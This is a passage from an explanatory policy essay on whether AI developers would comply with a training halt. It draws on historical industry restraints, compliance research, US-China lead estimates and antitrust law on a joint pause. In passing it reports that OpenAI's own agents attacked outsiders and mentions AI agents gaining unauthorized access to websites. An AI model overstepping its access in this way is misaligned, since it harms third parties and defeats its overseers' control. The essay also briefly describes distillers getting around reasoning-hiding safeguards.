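Cigarette makers advertised partly to win smokers from one another. If only one company had stopped advertising on television, it could have lost customers to the other eight. If all nine stopped, each would save money and no rival would still be advertising there. In the two-firm model, R (the payoff when both firms stop) was probably higher than P (the payoff when neither stops), and S (the payoff for stopping alone) was lower than both.

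Mother Jones argues that Cullman also saw a chance to keep out new companies, because launching a brand without television would be prohibitively expensive. That is the magazine's interpretation of his motives, but the suspicion that a joint restraint would protect established companies came up again in the 1990s, when the tobacco industry sought antitrust immunity as part of a legal settlement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that the industry's profits could rise substantially, partly because of the exemption. FTC staff estimated that manufacturers would get about two-thirds of any extra revenue from closer coordination. Critics of the AI companies' request for an exemption make a similar argument, although a pause in training wouldn't directly set prices.

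In 1969, the companies were acting partly under pressure from regulators. The FCC and the FTC had both been preparing stricter rules, and both promised to drop them if the industry's plan worked. According to an FTC working paper, the agency had already arranged several industry-wide agreements with cigarette advertisers without formal litigation. The threat of stricter rules probably helped bring the nine companies together, so their offer is weaker evidence of what rivals would do without such a threat.

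Congress then banned the commercials, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* records. The companies no longer needed an agreement to leave the air together, since each was obeying a statute. The ban was easy to enforce because stations needed a federal license and anyone could see or hear an illegal commercial. New and foreign cigarette brands couldn't buy the airtime that the nine companies had given up. The ban didn't cover newspapers and magazines, so they could compete for the money that companies had spent on television.

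An AI halt could use the same method by forbidding cloud companies from renting out chips for large training runs. This would work less well against developers that own their data centers, because they don't need to rent chips.

The manufacturers still disputed the details. As the ban approached, they asked a court to make stations that broadcast anti-smoking announcements give time to opposing views. The U.S. Court of Appeals sided with the FCC, which had ruled that stations didn't have to. A separate free-speech challenge to the ban reached the Supreme Court in 1972 but didn't overturn it. So an industry that accepts a general restriction may still go to court over how regulators apply it.

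### Why regulated firms comply

Historical cases show what firms did but seldom why. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) questioned companies to find out whether punishing one polluter makes other firms more careful and, if so, whether fear is the reason.

The researchers chose eight cases from 2000 in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced serious penalties, including prison sentences and fines of over $1 million. They then telephoned other facilities in the same industries and states and interviewed the environmental compliance manager at 233 of them. They asked the managers which penalties they remembered, how likely they thought a violator was to be caught and fined, and whether news of a penalty had ever led their company to change anything.

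Only 42% of the managers recognized the case from their own industry, but 89% remembered at least one fine against another company. About 63% said their company had taken some action after hearing about a penalty. Most had reviewed their existing programs, and 32% had installed new equipment.

The results didn't fit the usual theory, in which a firm hears about a penalty, becomes more afraid of being caught and spends more on compliance. Managers who considered detection and a fine more likely were no more likely to report that their company had acted. But each specific penalty case a manager could describe, up to two, multiplied the odds of reporting action by about 2.7. Knowing about more cases had no clear link with a greater sense of risk.

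Thornton and colleagues conclude that most of these firms already intended to obey the law, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check their own operations and reassured them that competitors who broke the rules would be punished. When the managers learned the actual penalty in their industry's case, 85% called it reasonable, and most of those who objected thought it too lenient. Many also expressed disapproval of violators. These answers are consistent with a wish to see cheaters punished, but the survey didn't ask managers whether a rival's punishment had reassured them, so that part of the explanation is the researchers' inference.

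Chester Bowles, who ran the federal price control agency during World War II, thought that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the government caught and punished the 5%. His figures were a rule of thumb, but his description of the 75% is close to conditional compliance, the willingness to obey if rivals do the same.

The rule of thumb is harder to apply to five AI developers. In an industry with hundreds of firms, the government can reassure everyone else by punishing a few cheaters each year. If one of five frontier developers cheats, the others may fall behind before the government punishes it. They would probably need the reassurance of regular inspections rather than occasional punishments.

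*Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004), a companion study based on longer interviews with managers of electroplating and chemical plants, also suggests that steady inspection works. Years of inspection and enforcement together influenced the managers far more than news of particular penalties.

Other research gives fear a larger role. A literature review published by the EPA found strong evidence that monitoring and enforcement substantially deter violations, both at the companies inspectors visit and at others. It also found that enforcement may significantly reduce pollution even where most companies already comply. Thornton and colleagues don't deny that enforcement changes behavior, so the disagreement is mainly about why it does. Pollution records alone can't show whether a firm that cut its pollution after a neighbor was fined was frightened, reminded or reassured.

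The survey has other limits as a guide to an AI halt. About 70% of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees, and many managers had only a vague idea of the penalties they faced. Among those who tried to estimate the fine in their industry's case, 68% guessed too low, by roughly a factor of ten. A frontier developer deciding whether to break a halt would have lawyers to estimate the penalty and a strong reason to get it right. The firms may also have exaggerated their good behavior, since they reported it themselves.

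More importantly, the US government had seriously enforced environmental laws for over 25 years by the time of the survey. Thornton and colleagues warn that penalties against other firms may affect compliance more when a program is new. An AI halt would be new, so no developer would have seen the government punish a violator. Regulators might have to deter the first cheater through fear of punishment before they could reassure other developers.

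### Losing sales and losing a race

An AI halt would probably lack the patriotic pressure that gold miners faced in 1942. When MacBoyle argued against the gold restrictions in Washington, a military officer asked him, "Don't you want to win the war?" MacBoyle learned to open conversations by describing how patriotic miners were. An AI executive might use patriotism to argue against a halt, since President Trump already describes AI as something one country will win.

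Companies also find it easier to stop when they have other income. The carmakers had military contracts, and the cigarette companies could still sell cigarettes. The gold mines and drilling suppliers had little to replace the income they lost, and they sued. AI developers could keep selling access to their existing models, so at first they would be closer to the cigarette companies. But they have borrowed and raised money on the expectation of rapid growth, and a years-long halt could leave some unable to pay for data centers they had already ordered.

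Inspectors had an easier job in all four cases than they would in an AI halt. A large mine or car factory is hard to run secretly, a deepwater rig is visible from a passing boat, and a television commercial only works if people see it. A training run is harder to spot because the same data center may also be serving customers.

A firm's possible gain from cheating was also more limited. Gold left underground in 1942 was still there in 1945 and still worth $35 an ounce, although flooding and collapsing tunnels could make it expensive to reach. A mine that broke the order would have earned some extra money, but it couldn't have used that gold to dig faster than every other mine from then on. An AI developer might gain a similar lasting advantage if a secretly trained model helped it build the next one while its rivals complied with the halt.

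## How foreign rivals change the calculation

A US halt would bind developers in the United States but not in China, where companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba could keep training. That could make American firms less willing to obey the halt and the government less willing to impose or maintain it. A halt could also push work and researchers abroad. Heavier penalties can deter companies from cheating, but they don't address a president's fear of losing to China.

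### Why an American firm might resist

A company under a halt can keep selling its existing models, so it loses little to foreign rivals until their models are about as good. After that, customers have a reason to leave, and complying becomes more expensive every month. In the two-firm model, this lowers R, the payoff from stopping together, while a firm that cheated could still keep pace with Chinese firms. The government would therefore need a larger penalty as the halt went on.

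Nobody knows how quickly customers would leave for foreign rivals. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes DeepSeek and Moonshot as a threat to the market share of Anthropic and OpenAI because they offer nearly comparable models, often at a fraction of the cost. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to hurt American developers but doubts that Chinese ones would necessarily gain the lost revenue. A bank wary of Chinese models might keep its older American one. Washington could also protect the home market. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Chinese developers already fear it will restrict or ban their open-weight models. But a US ban wouldn't stop customers in other countries from switching.

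Companies could also resist a halt legally, by citing foreign competition when they lobby to end it, and penalties for secret training would not deter them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used competition with China to oppose regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors. A company under a halt could make the same argument more convincingly, because the order would stop its work while Chinese firms continued theirs.

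### How far ahead American developers are

Whether a government would listen depends partly on the size of the American lead. Amodei wrote in his second essay that US frontier companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model*, 2026). This is one executive's judgment, and "rarely more than" makes the figure closer to a ceiling than an average.

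Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average, as ChinaTalk reports. Epoch dates each model by its public release, which probably understates the US lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while some evidence suggests that Chinese developers rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds about two months to correct for this.

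The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, started from computing power instead. It estimated that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated that Chinese developers cut the lead by about 6.5 months by training on the outputs of American models. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to Epoch's estimate, but it depends on scarce evidence about how much such copying helps.

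Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models lag "by several months or more" on benchmarks that cover mathematics, coding and long tasks.

China's lag also varies by skill, which a single number can't show. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps with little human help. Most AI research is software work, so China could be several months behind overall but less far behind in the skill that most helps to build the next model.

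### How much of the lead a halt would use up

The effect of a halt on the lead depends on three quantities:

remaining lead = L − rH

L is the lead in months when the halt begins, and H is the length of the halt in months. The follower's rate of catching up, r, is the number of months of the lead it closes in each month of the halt.

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and halts for six months. If r = 1, it is still two months ahead when it resumes, and if r = 0.5, it is five months ahead. With a four-month lead and r = 1, the result is −2, meaning the follower is now two months ahead. The table gives the remaining lead, in months, after a six-month halt.

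| Lead at the start | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| 6 months | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 8 months | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 12 months | 9 | 6 | 3 |

If r is 1, a six-month halt would use up the whole lead at the low end of Amodei's range (six months) but only half of it at the high end (twelve months).

A government would probably end a halt before its lead was gone. If it wanted to keep a margin of m months, the longest halt it could accept would be (L − m)/r. With an eight-month lead and a three-month margin, the limit is five months at r = 1 and ten months at r = 0.5.

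Companies that expect the government to lift the order once Chinese models come close can estimate the date themselves and prepare by storing data and planning training runs. They may also doubt that officials would severely punish a violation that had kept the country ahead. Foreign competition would then reduce the penalty companies expect while raising the penalty needed to deter them.

### What slows a follower down

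A follower gets a lot of help from the leader. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind someone else. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower can also copy proven methods or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less, and some followers steal secrets.

A halt would leave Chinese developers without new American models to learn from. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Without copying, Chinese developers would be about 13 months behind instead of 6.5. If all their help from American models ended on the first day of a halt, and none of their earlier copying saved them later work, they would need 13 months to close the 6.5-month gap, so r would be 0.5.

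Both assumptions favor the United States. Companies would keep selling their existing models during a halt, so Chinese developers could go on learning from them. In that case, r might start near 1 and fall as Chinese models approached the best American ones on sale. Learning from American models can help Chinese developers catch up, but it can't by itself put them ahead.

American companies have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic claims, according to ChinaTalk, that early evidence shows a 90–99% fall in the data distillers collect. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers already give Chinese customers access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell those customers' prompts and the model's answers as training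 data.

Hiding the reasoning also protects a model's coding ability less well than its mathematical ability. A customer can see which files the model edits and can test the finished code, so a rival can learn from the model's actions alone. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February, the Chinese company MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of 16 million exchanges and focused on agentic coding. Alibaba's campaign, revealed in September, involved 151 million exchanges. To reduce r much further during a halt, the government might have to restrict access to models already on sale. American companies would then lose some of the revenue that makes a halt bearable.

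Chips are the other main limit on Chinese developers. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips that foreign data centers rent out to Chinese companies. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. Singh cites an IFP estimate that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

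Even a perfectly enforced rule might add only a little to the lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling counts equally, IFP's 13 months works out to about 3.25 months per doubling. At that rate, cutting China's computing power by a quarter would eventually add about 1.3 months.

By the same conversion, a cap on computing power appears to sacrifice less of the American lead than a halt. If American developers gave up half their computing power, their lead would eventually shrink by about 3.25 months and then hold steady, whereas in a halt it would keep shrinking every month. This is one reason ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own more safely than many people assume. The conversion is only a rough guide, since past growth may not predict how much each doubling will be worth.

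Chinese developers might make up for scarce chips with cleverer methods. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason to expect companies with less computing power to find such methods faster. American developers can run more experiments, and they also learn from Chinese innovations.

### What speeds a follower up

Smuggled chips would raise r. Singh reported that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Stolen model weights could help foreign rivals more, because the thief gets a finished model without training it.

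Some designs for a halt would help foreign rivals by accident. If companies had to publish their safety research, as the AI Futures Project suggests, Chinese developers could use any of it that also made models more capable.

The largest uncertainty is AI's growing role in building AI, which METR considers the main cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If a Chinese developer reached the same stage during a halt, it might also speed up, and r could rise above 1. Its smaller supply of chips would probably reduce the gain. But at r = 1.5, a six-month halt would turn an eight-month lead into a one-month deficit. A halt that began after AI had started to speed up research would therefore put more of the lead at risk than an earlier halt of the same length.

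### Whether the work would move abroad

An American company might try to train its next model in another country. It wouldn't have to move any equipment if it already rented or owned chips there. An order limited to data centers on US soil would allow this, but one covering every company headquartered in the United States, wherever it trains, would prohibit it unless the company moved its headquarters abroad.

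As written, the November chip rule wouldn't keep American developers from training models abroad during a halt. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. But The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exception for companies based in the United States that meet reporting requirements. Under that exception, an American developer could still send chips to Malaysia for its own training run. The government would have to suspend the exception during a halt, or at least use the companies' reports to decide where to send inspectors.

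A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape a halt would lose the exception and need a license for new chips there. The rule could slow a move that took years and required new data centers. But the developer could still try to use the chips it already had, so the rule might not stop a move that used existing data centers.

The limit on data centers that serve Chinese customers could be a model for a stricter order. It is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full power, and linked data centers count as one. At the earlier rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 750 chips would take more than a year to finish a training run of 10^25 operations and about a century to finish one of 10^27. If the government held American developers to the same limit overseas, they couldn't train a frontier model there in any reasonable time.

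Researchers can move more easily than data centers. A halt on training wouldn't by itself stop an engineer from joining a foreign developer, and the engineer's knowledge could raise r even without any transfer of chips. The longer a halt lasted, the more attractive foreign job offers would become to people whose projects had stopped.

### A model of two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when two countries would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest, which bears on whether a government could expect China to stop too. Most of the researchers work at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

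Each country either races or pauses. Racing improves its chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both countries. A winner that paused has none. The model has four parameters:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much better it is to win than to lose. At 1, the loser gets nothing, while at lower values it shares some of the benefits.
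- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C):** how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, the country that is ahead is less certain to win.

The two countries can end up in one of four situations. In "Safe Harmony", both fear catastrophe enough to pause. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, so each country pauses only if it expects the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard keeps racing, the outcome many Americans fear from a US halt.

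The laggard keeps racing against a paused frontrunner if

C < [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1.

Here s = 0.85 is the chance that a winner that raced avoids catastrophe, and P is the frontrunner's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. P equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so it is one half when the countries are level and rises toward 1 as the gap Δ grows.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the condition is approximately C < 5.18P − 1. A laggard that is almost level stops if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the gap is 0.2, P is about 0.88 and the laggard stops only when C reaches about 3.6. The threshold is higher because the laggard would have only a 12% chance of winning if both countries paused, but a 38% chance if it raced alone.

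The frontrunner, by contrast, will pause at the same gap once C reaches about 1.4, even if the laggard races. If both countries thought a catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good (a C of 2), the frontrunner would pause and the laggard would race. A large lead therefore makes the frontrunner more willing to pause but the laggard less willing to join.

Reducing the prize, W, can lead the laggard to stop. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, a laggard 0.2 behind stops when C reaches about 2.2 rather than 3.6. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold to about 1.6, because a small difference in capability is then a less reliable guide to who will win. A leading country could try to reduce W by promising to share the benefits of its technology, but its rival would have to believe the promise.

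The model may overstate how safe pausing is. It assumes that a country that pauses and later wins has removed every risk of catastrophe, although a real halt might end with the safety problems unsolved. It also treats each country as one decision-maker with a single choice, and it leaves out how either country would verify that the other had paused.

Roussel and colleagues point to polls, expert warnings and government summits as evidence that the perceived value of C is rising. One poll they cite found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until developers could show that it was safe and controllable. But the people who would decide on a halt may feel differently. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump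 Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

### Slowing down while holding China back

Amodei wants to slow development at home and keep China as far behind as possible. In his September essay, he asked the government not to sell China advanced chips and to crack down on smuggling and unauthorized distillation, NDTV reported. In November, he again asked it to maintain export controls while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. The second aim helps the first, because export controls can increase L and reduce r, which allows a longer slowdown. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how much democracies can slow by themselves.

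His plan would be harder to extend to China. In the two-state model, a wider gap makes the laggard less willing to pause, and Chinese leaders could easily see a request to slow down as an attempt to keep them behind. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times took it that way, accusing Amodei of trying to protect American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The accusation is partly fair, since Amodei has said he wants democracies to keep the largest possible lead.

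The Trump administration shares Amodei's wish to stay ahead of China but refuses to slow down. In the Shenzhen speech, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. His record on chips is mixed. He has been open to selling China some powerful Nvidia chips, according to NDTV, although Beijing has avoided buying them in order to develop its own industry. The November rule was much stricter. If the rule works, it will give the government more room for a halt, though the president doesn't want one.

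The Chinese government has said more about cooperation than about speed. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping told Trump at the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That isn't an offer to stop training, and Xi has also promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities, which would be hard to combine with a halt.

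Several critics think American politicians exaggerate the race. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI and mainly want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and public services. But companies may have other goals. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. If Chan is right about the government but Alibaba continues, r could stay high even without a national decision to race.

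Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and many other things also matter. If he is right, losing a few months of the lead would do less harm than Trump or Amodei fears. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, so even a critic of the race argument may oppose a one-sided halt.

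Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety laws would add 1–2% to the cost of a training run. An American developer able to train a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would shorten the lead by about three days. This is a good argument against opposing all safety rules because of China, but it doesn't defend a halt, which would shorten the lead far more. The article adds that most people who want a pause want one that includes China.

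### The US–China dialogue

If China also stopped, r would fall to zero and the length of a halt would no longer affect the lead. The US and Chinese governments have begun discussing AI, but not a halt. Trump and Xi first agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At the Washington summit in September, they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled the next talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

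The incident channel could work without the US or China giving up any AI development. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Those reporting systems could help in a later halt, because officials would already know whom to contact and what each company had to disclose, but they wouldn't reveal a secret training run that caused no incident.

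In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had begun important work by establishing an AI dialogue with China. He also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the dialogue still had to be settled when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

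These agreements cover accidents and the use of AI, but they don't commit either country to limiting training. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

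IFP recommends that the two governments also use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying each other's compliance. They could start this work before either was willing to slow down. Doing so would let them act sooner if an accident changed their minds, because neither could safely stop for long without a way to check on the other.

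Disputes over trade and chips may also hurt the talks. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China can answer new export controls by restricting the rare earths that American manufacturers need. The chip rules that would protect the US lead during a halt could therefore end the talks needed to make the halt mutual.

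## How antitrust law treats an agreement among rivals to pause

If the government doesn't order a halt, American developers could try to agree on a pause among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 antitrust law, makes it illegal for companies to restrain trade through any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy". The Supreme Court has long read this to cover only unreasonable restraints. But courts are especially suspicious of agreements between competitors, known as horizontal agreements, and a joint pause would be one.

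Several parties could take developers to court over a pause. Nicholas Felstead, an antitrust researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, lists them in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The Justice Department and the FTC can bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Even if federal officials promised not to sue, the states and customers still could.

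### Whether the companies agreed

A company that decides independently to stop training doesn't break Section 1, even if its rivals stop soon afterwards. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because it mostly described similar behavior, and each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory. Customers suing over an AI pause would likewise need facts that pointed to an agreement. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 have an obvious explanation other than an agreement, since its own agents had attacked outsiders.

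Companies can form an agreement without a contract or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients, so every distributor knew its rivals had received the same request. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court ruled that knowing the plan called for joint action and then taking part in it was enough to establish an agreement.

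That ruling should worry a developer that makes conditional promises. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, as Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Anthropic's statement alone isn't an agreement, but if OpenAI and Google answered that they would stop on the same terms, and all three then stopped, a judge could easily see an offer and two acceptances.

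A company may lawfully watch what a rival does and adjust its own plans, but it risks violating antitrust law if it promises to stop in exchange for the rival's promise to do the same. Yet if no developer can safely make such a promise, each has a reason to wait until the others have stopped, the problem Fudenberg and Koh found in their model.

Inviting rivals to collude can cause a company legal trouble even if none of them accepts. The FTC has challenged such invitations under a separate law that bans unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with stock analysts to tell his only major rival how their price war could end. Amodei's September essay differs because he was arguing about public policy rather than signaling prices, and he acknowledged that some coordination would need government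 mediation or a waiver.

Felstead points out that an effective pause needs commitments, notices of failed tests, verification and consequences for cheating. Those same features would show a court that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. A vague understanding would leave less evidence, but it would also give a skeptical rival little reason to stop.

### Whether the pause is a bare limit on output

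Once a court finds an agreement, it has to choose a test. It judges most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harms to competition against their benefits. It condemns a few kinds under the per se rule, without considering whether they did any good. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court described restrictions on price and output as "paradigmatic examples" of what Congress meant to prohibit.

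A pause looks like a restriction on output because the companies would agree not to produce new models for a time. They could argue that customers can still buy as much AI as before, since existing models would stay on sale. But antitrust law also protects competition to develop better products, and customers lose out if a pause delays a better model from March to September.

The football case may be the developers' best hope of avoiding the per se rule. The Court used the rule of reason there because teams can't produce a game without agreeing on some rules. Felstead adds that judges may hold back from the per se rule when they have little experience of an arrangement, which is certainly true of a pause in AI training. The comparison is weak, though, because a developer can build and sell a model without help from its rivals. Avoiding the per se rule also wouldn't guarantee a win, since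 the Court still ruled against the NCAA's television plan under the rule of reason.

Companies can also defend a limit as an ancillary restraint, one that supports a larger legitimate project and is reasonably necessary to it. Suppose two developers pool staff and chips to test whether their models could be used to build biological weapons, and agree not to release those models until the work is done. A court might accept that delay as part of the joint testing. If they instead agreed to stop all large training runs and added a small research program to the contract, the limit would go far beyond what the research needed.

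According to Holland & Knight, companies that agree to slow down together run a much greater legal risk than companies that jointly invest in safety research while each sets its own timetable. However, separate timetables remove the assurance that rivals will pause too, which is what makes a joint pause worth having.

If the developers persuaded the court to apply the rule of reason, it would probably follow the three steps the Supreme Court described in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The customers would first have to show that the pause substantially harmed competition in a particular market. This would be easier if all five frontier developers had joined than if only the two smallest had. The developers would then have to show that the pause benefited competition. The customers could respond that a less restrictive measure, such as shared testing without a pause, would have achieved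 the same benefit.

### Whether safety can justify it

The developers' real reason for pausing would be that continuing was dangerous. The leading case on that argument is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price by forbidding them to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to make low bids and do careless work that could endanger people.

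The U.S. Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It ruled that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so a court applying the rule of reason may ask only how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good. The Court didn't find that bad engineering was harmless, or that price competition never leads to it. It said that an industry's argument that its special features make competition harmful is "properly addressed to Congress". It also held that engineers' frequent work on projects affecting public safety didn't justify an exception.

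Amodei's argument for coordination resembles the engineers' defense. He and many of the July signers believe that competition pushes each developer to move faster than is safe. A judge could fully accept that belief and still rule against them under the precedent from the engineers' case.

The decision still allows some agreements on safety. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that ethical norms may sometimes regulate and promote competition, and a court can weigh them when they do. For instance, a common test that let customers compare the safety of Claude and Gemini might make the companies compete harder on safety. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed that the ban on bidding was illegal but thought the opinion went too far, because he didn't want to rule out every ethical rule that reduced competition overall.

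In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the defendants had an even more sympathetic cause. About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly defended poor people accused of crimes. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work. In September 1983 they stopped taking new cases until the city raised the rate. The courts nearly broke down, and within about two weeks the city agreed to pay $35 an hour for both.

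The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that higher fees would give defendants better lawyers. It still held the boycott illegal, because judges should not decide the "social utility or political wisdom" of a price-fixing agreement. An appeals court had required the FTC to prove that the lawyers had power over the market. Six justices disagreed, because every such agreement poses some threat to the free market. They compared the per se rule to laws against speeding and stunt flying, which apply even to a driver or pilot who hurts nobody. Three justices would have required more proof when a boycott was also a political protest.

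A court could distinguish a pause from the lawyers' agreement because a pause wouldn't fix a price. But if the court classified the pause as a bare restriction on output, the developers' good intentions would probably help them as little as the lawyers' did.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, holds that preventing a catastrophe protects output. This turns a safety argument into one that antitrust law recognizes. An industry that causes a disaster may lose its ability to supply products, or its customers. Suppose a pause deprives customers of the equivalent of one month of the industry's output, and a catastrophe would shut the industry down for ten years, or 120 months. The pause raises expected output if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 120, or about 0.8 percentage points.

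The calculation is simple, but the companies would have to prove the probability it relies on. Developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, and a plaintiff could quote Zuckerberg's view that companies already have good reasons to fix their models. A judge might also notice that, because a collapsed bridge carries no traffic, the engineers could have made the same argument as Lawrence.

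One good reply is that a bad bridge ruins one project, whereas an AI catastrophe could end the whole market and much else. Another is that clients can refuse to hire a careless engineer, but the risks from frontier AI, as Felstead notes, fall largely on people who aren't parties to any transaction and can't protect themselves by buying from someone else. He thinks a court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that starts only after a model fails a test, but he doesn't think a company's lawyers could count on it.

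Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former Justice Department antitrust official, has warned about agreements on quality. Companies compete on quality as well as price. If four developers agreed not to offer anything better than today's models, they would be fixing the quality of their products for as long as the agreement lasted. Lawrence's argument could still help them in a case under the rule of reason, but they would have to explain why customers were better off without better models.

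### Two cases against carmakers

Governments have twice taken action against carmakers for coordinating how they developed pollution controls. Both cases concerned technology rather than prices, which makes them closer to an AI pause than most antitrust cases.

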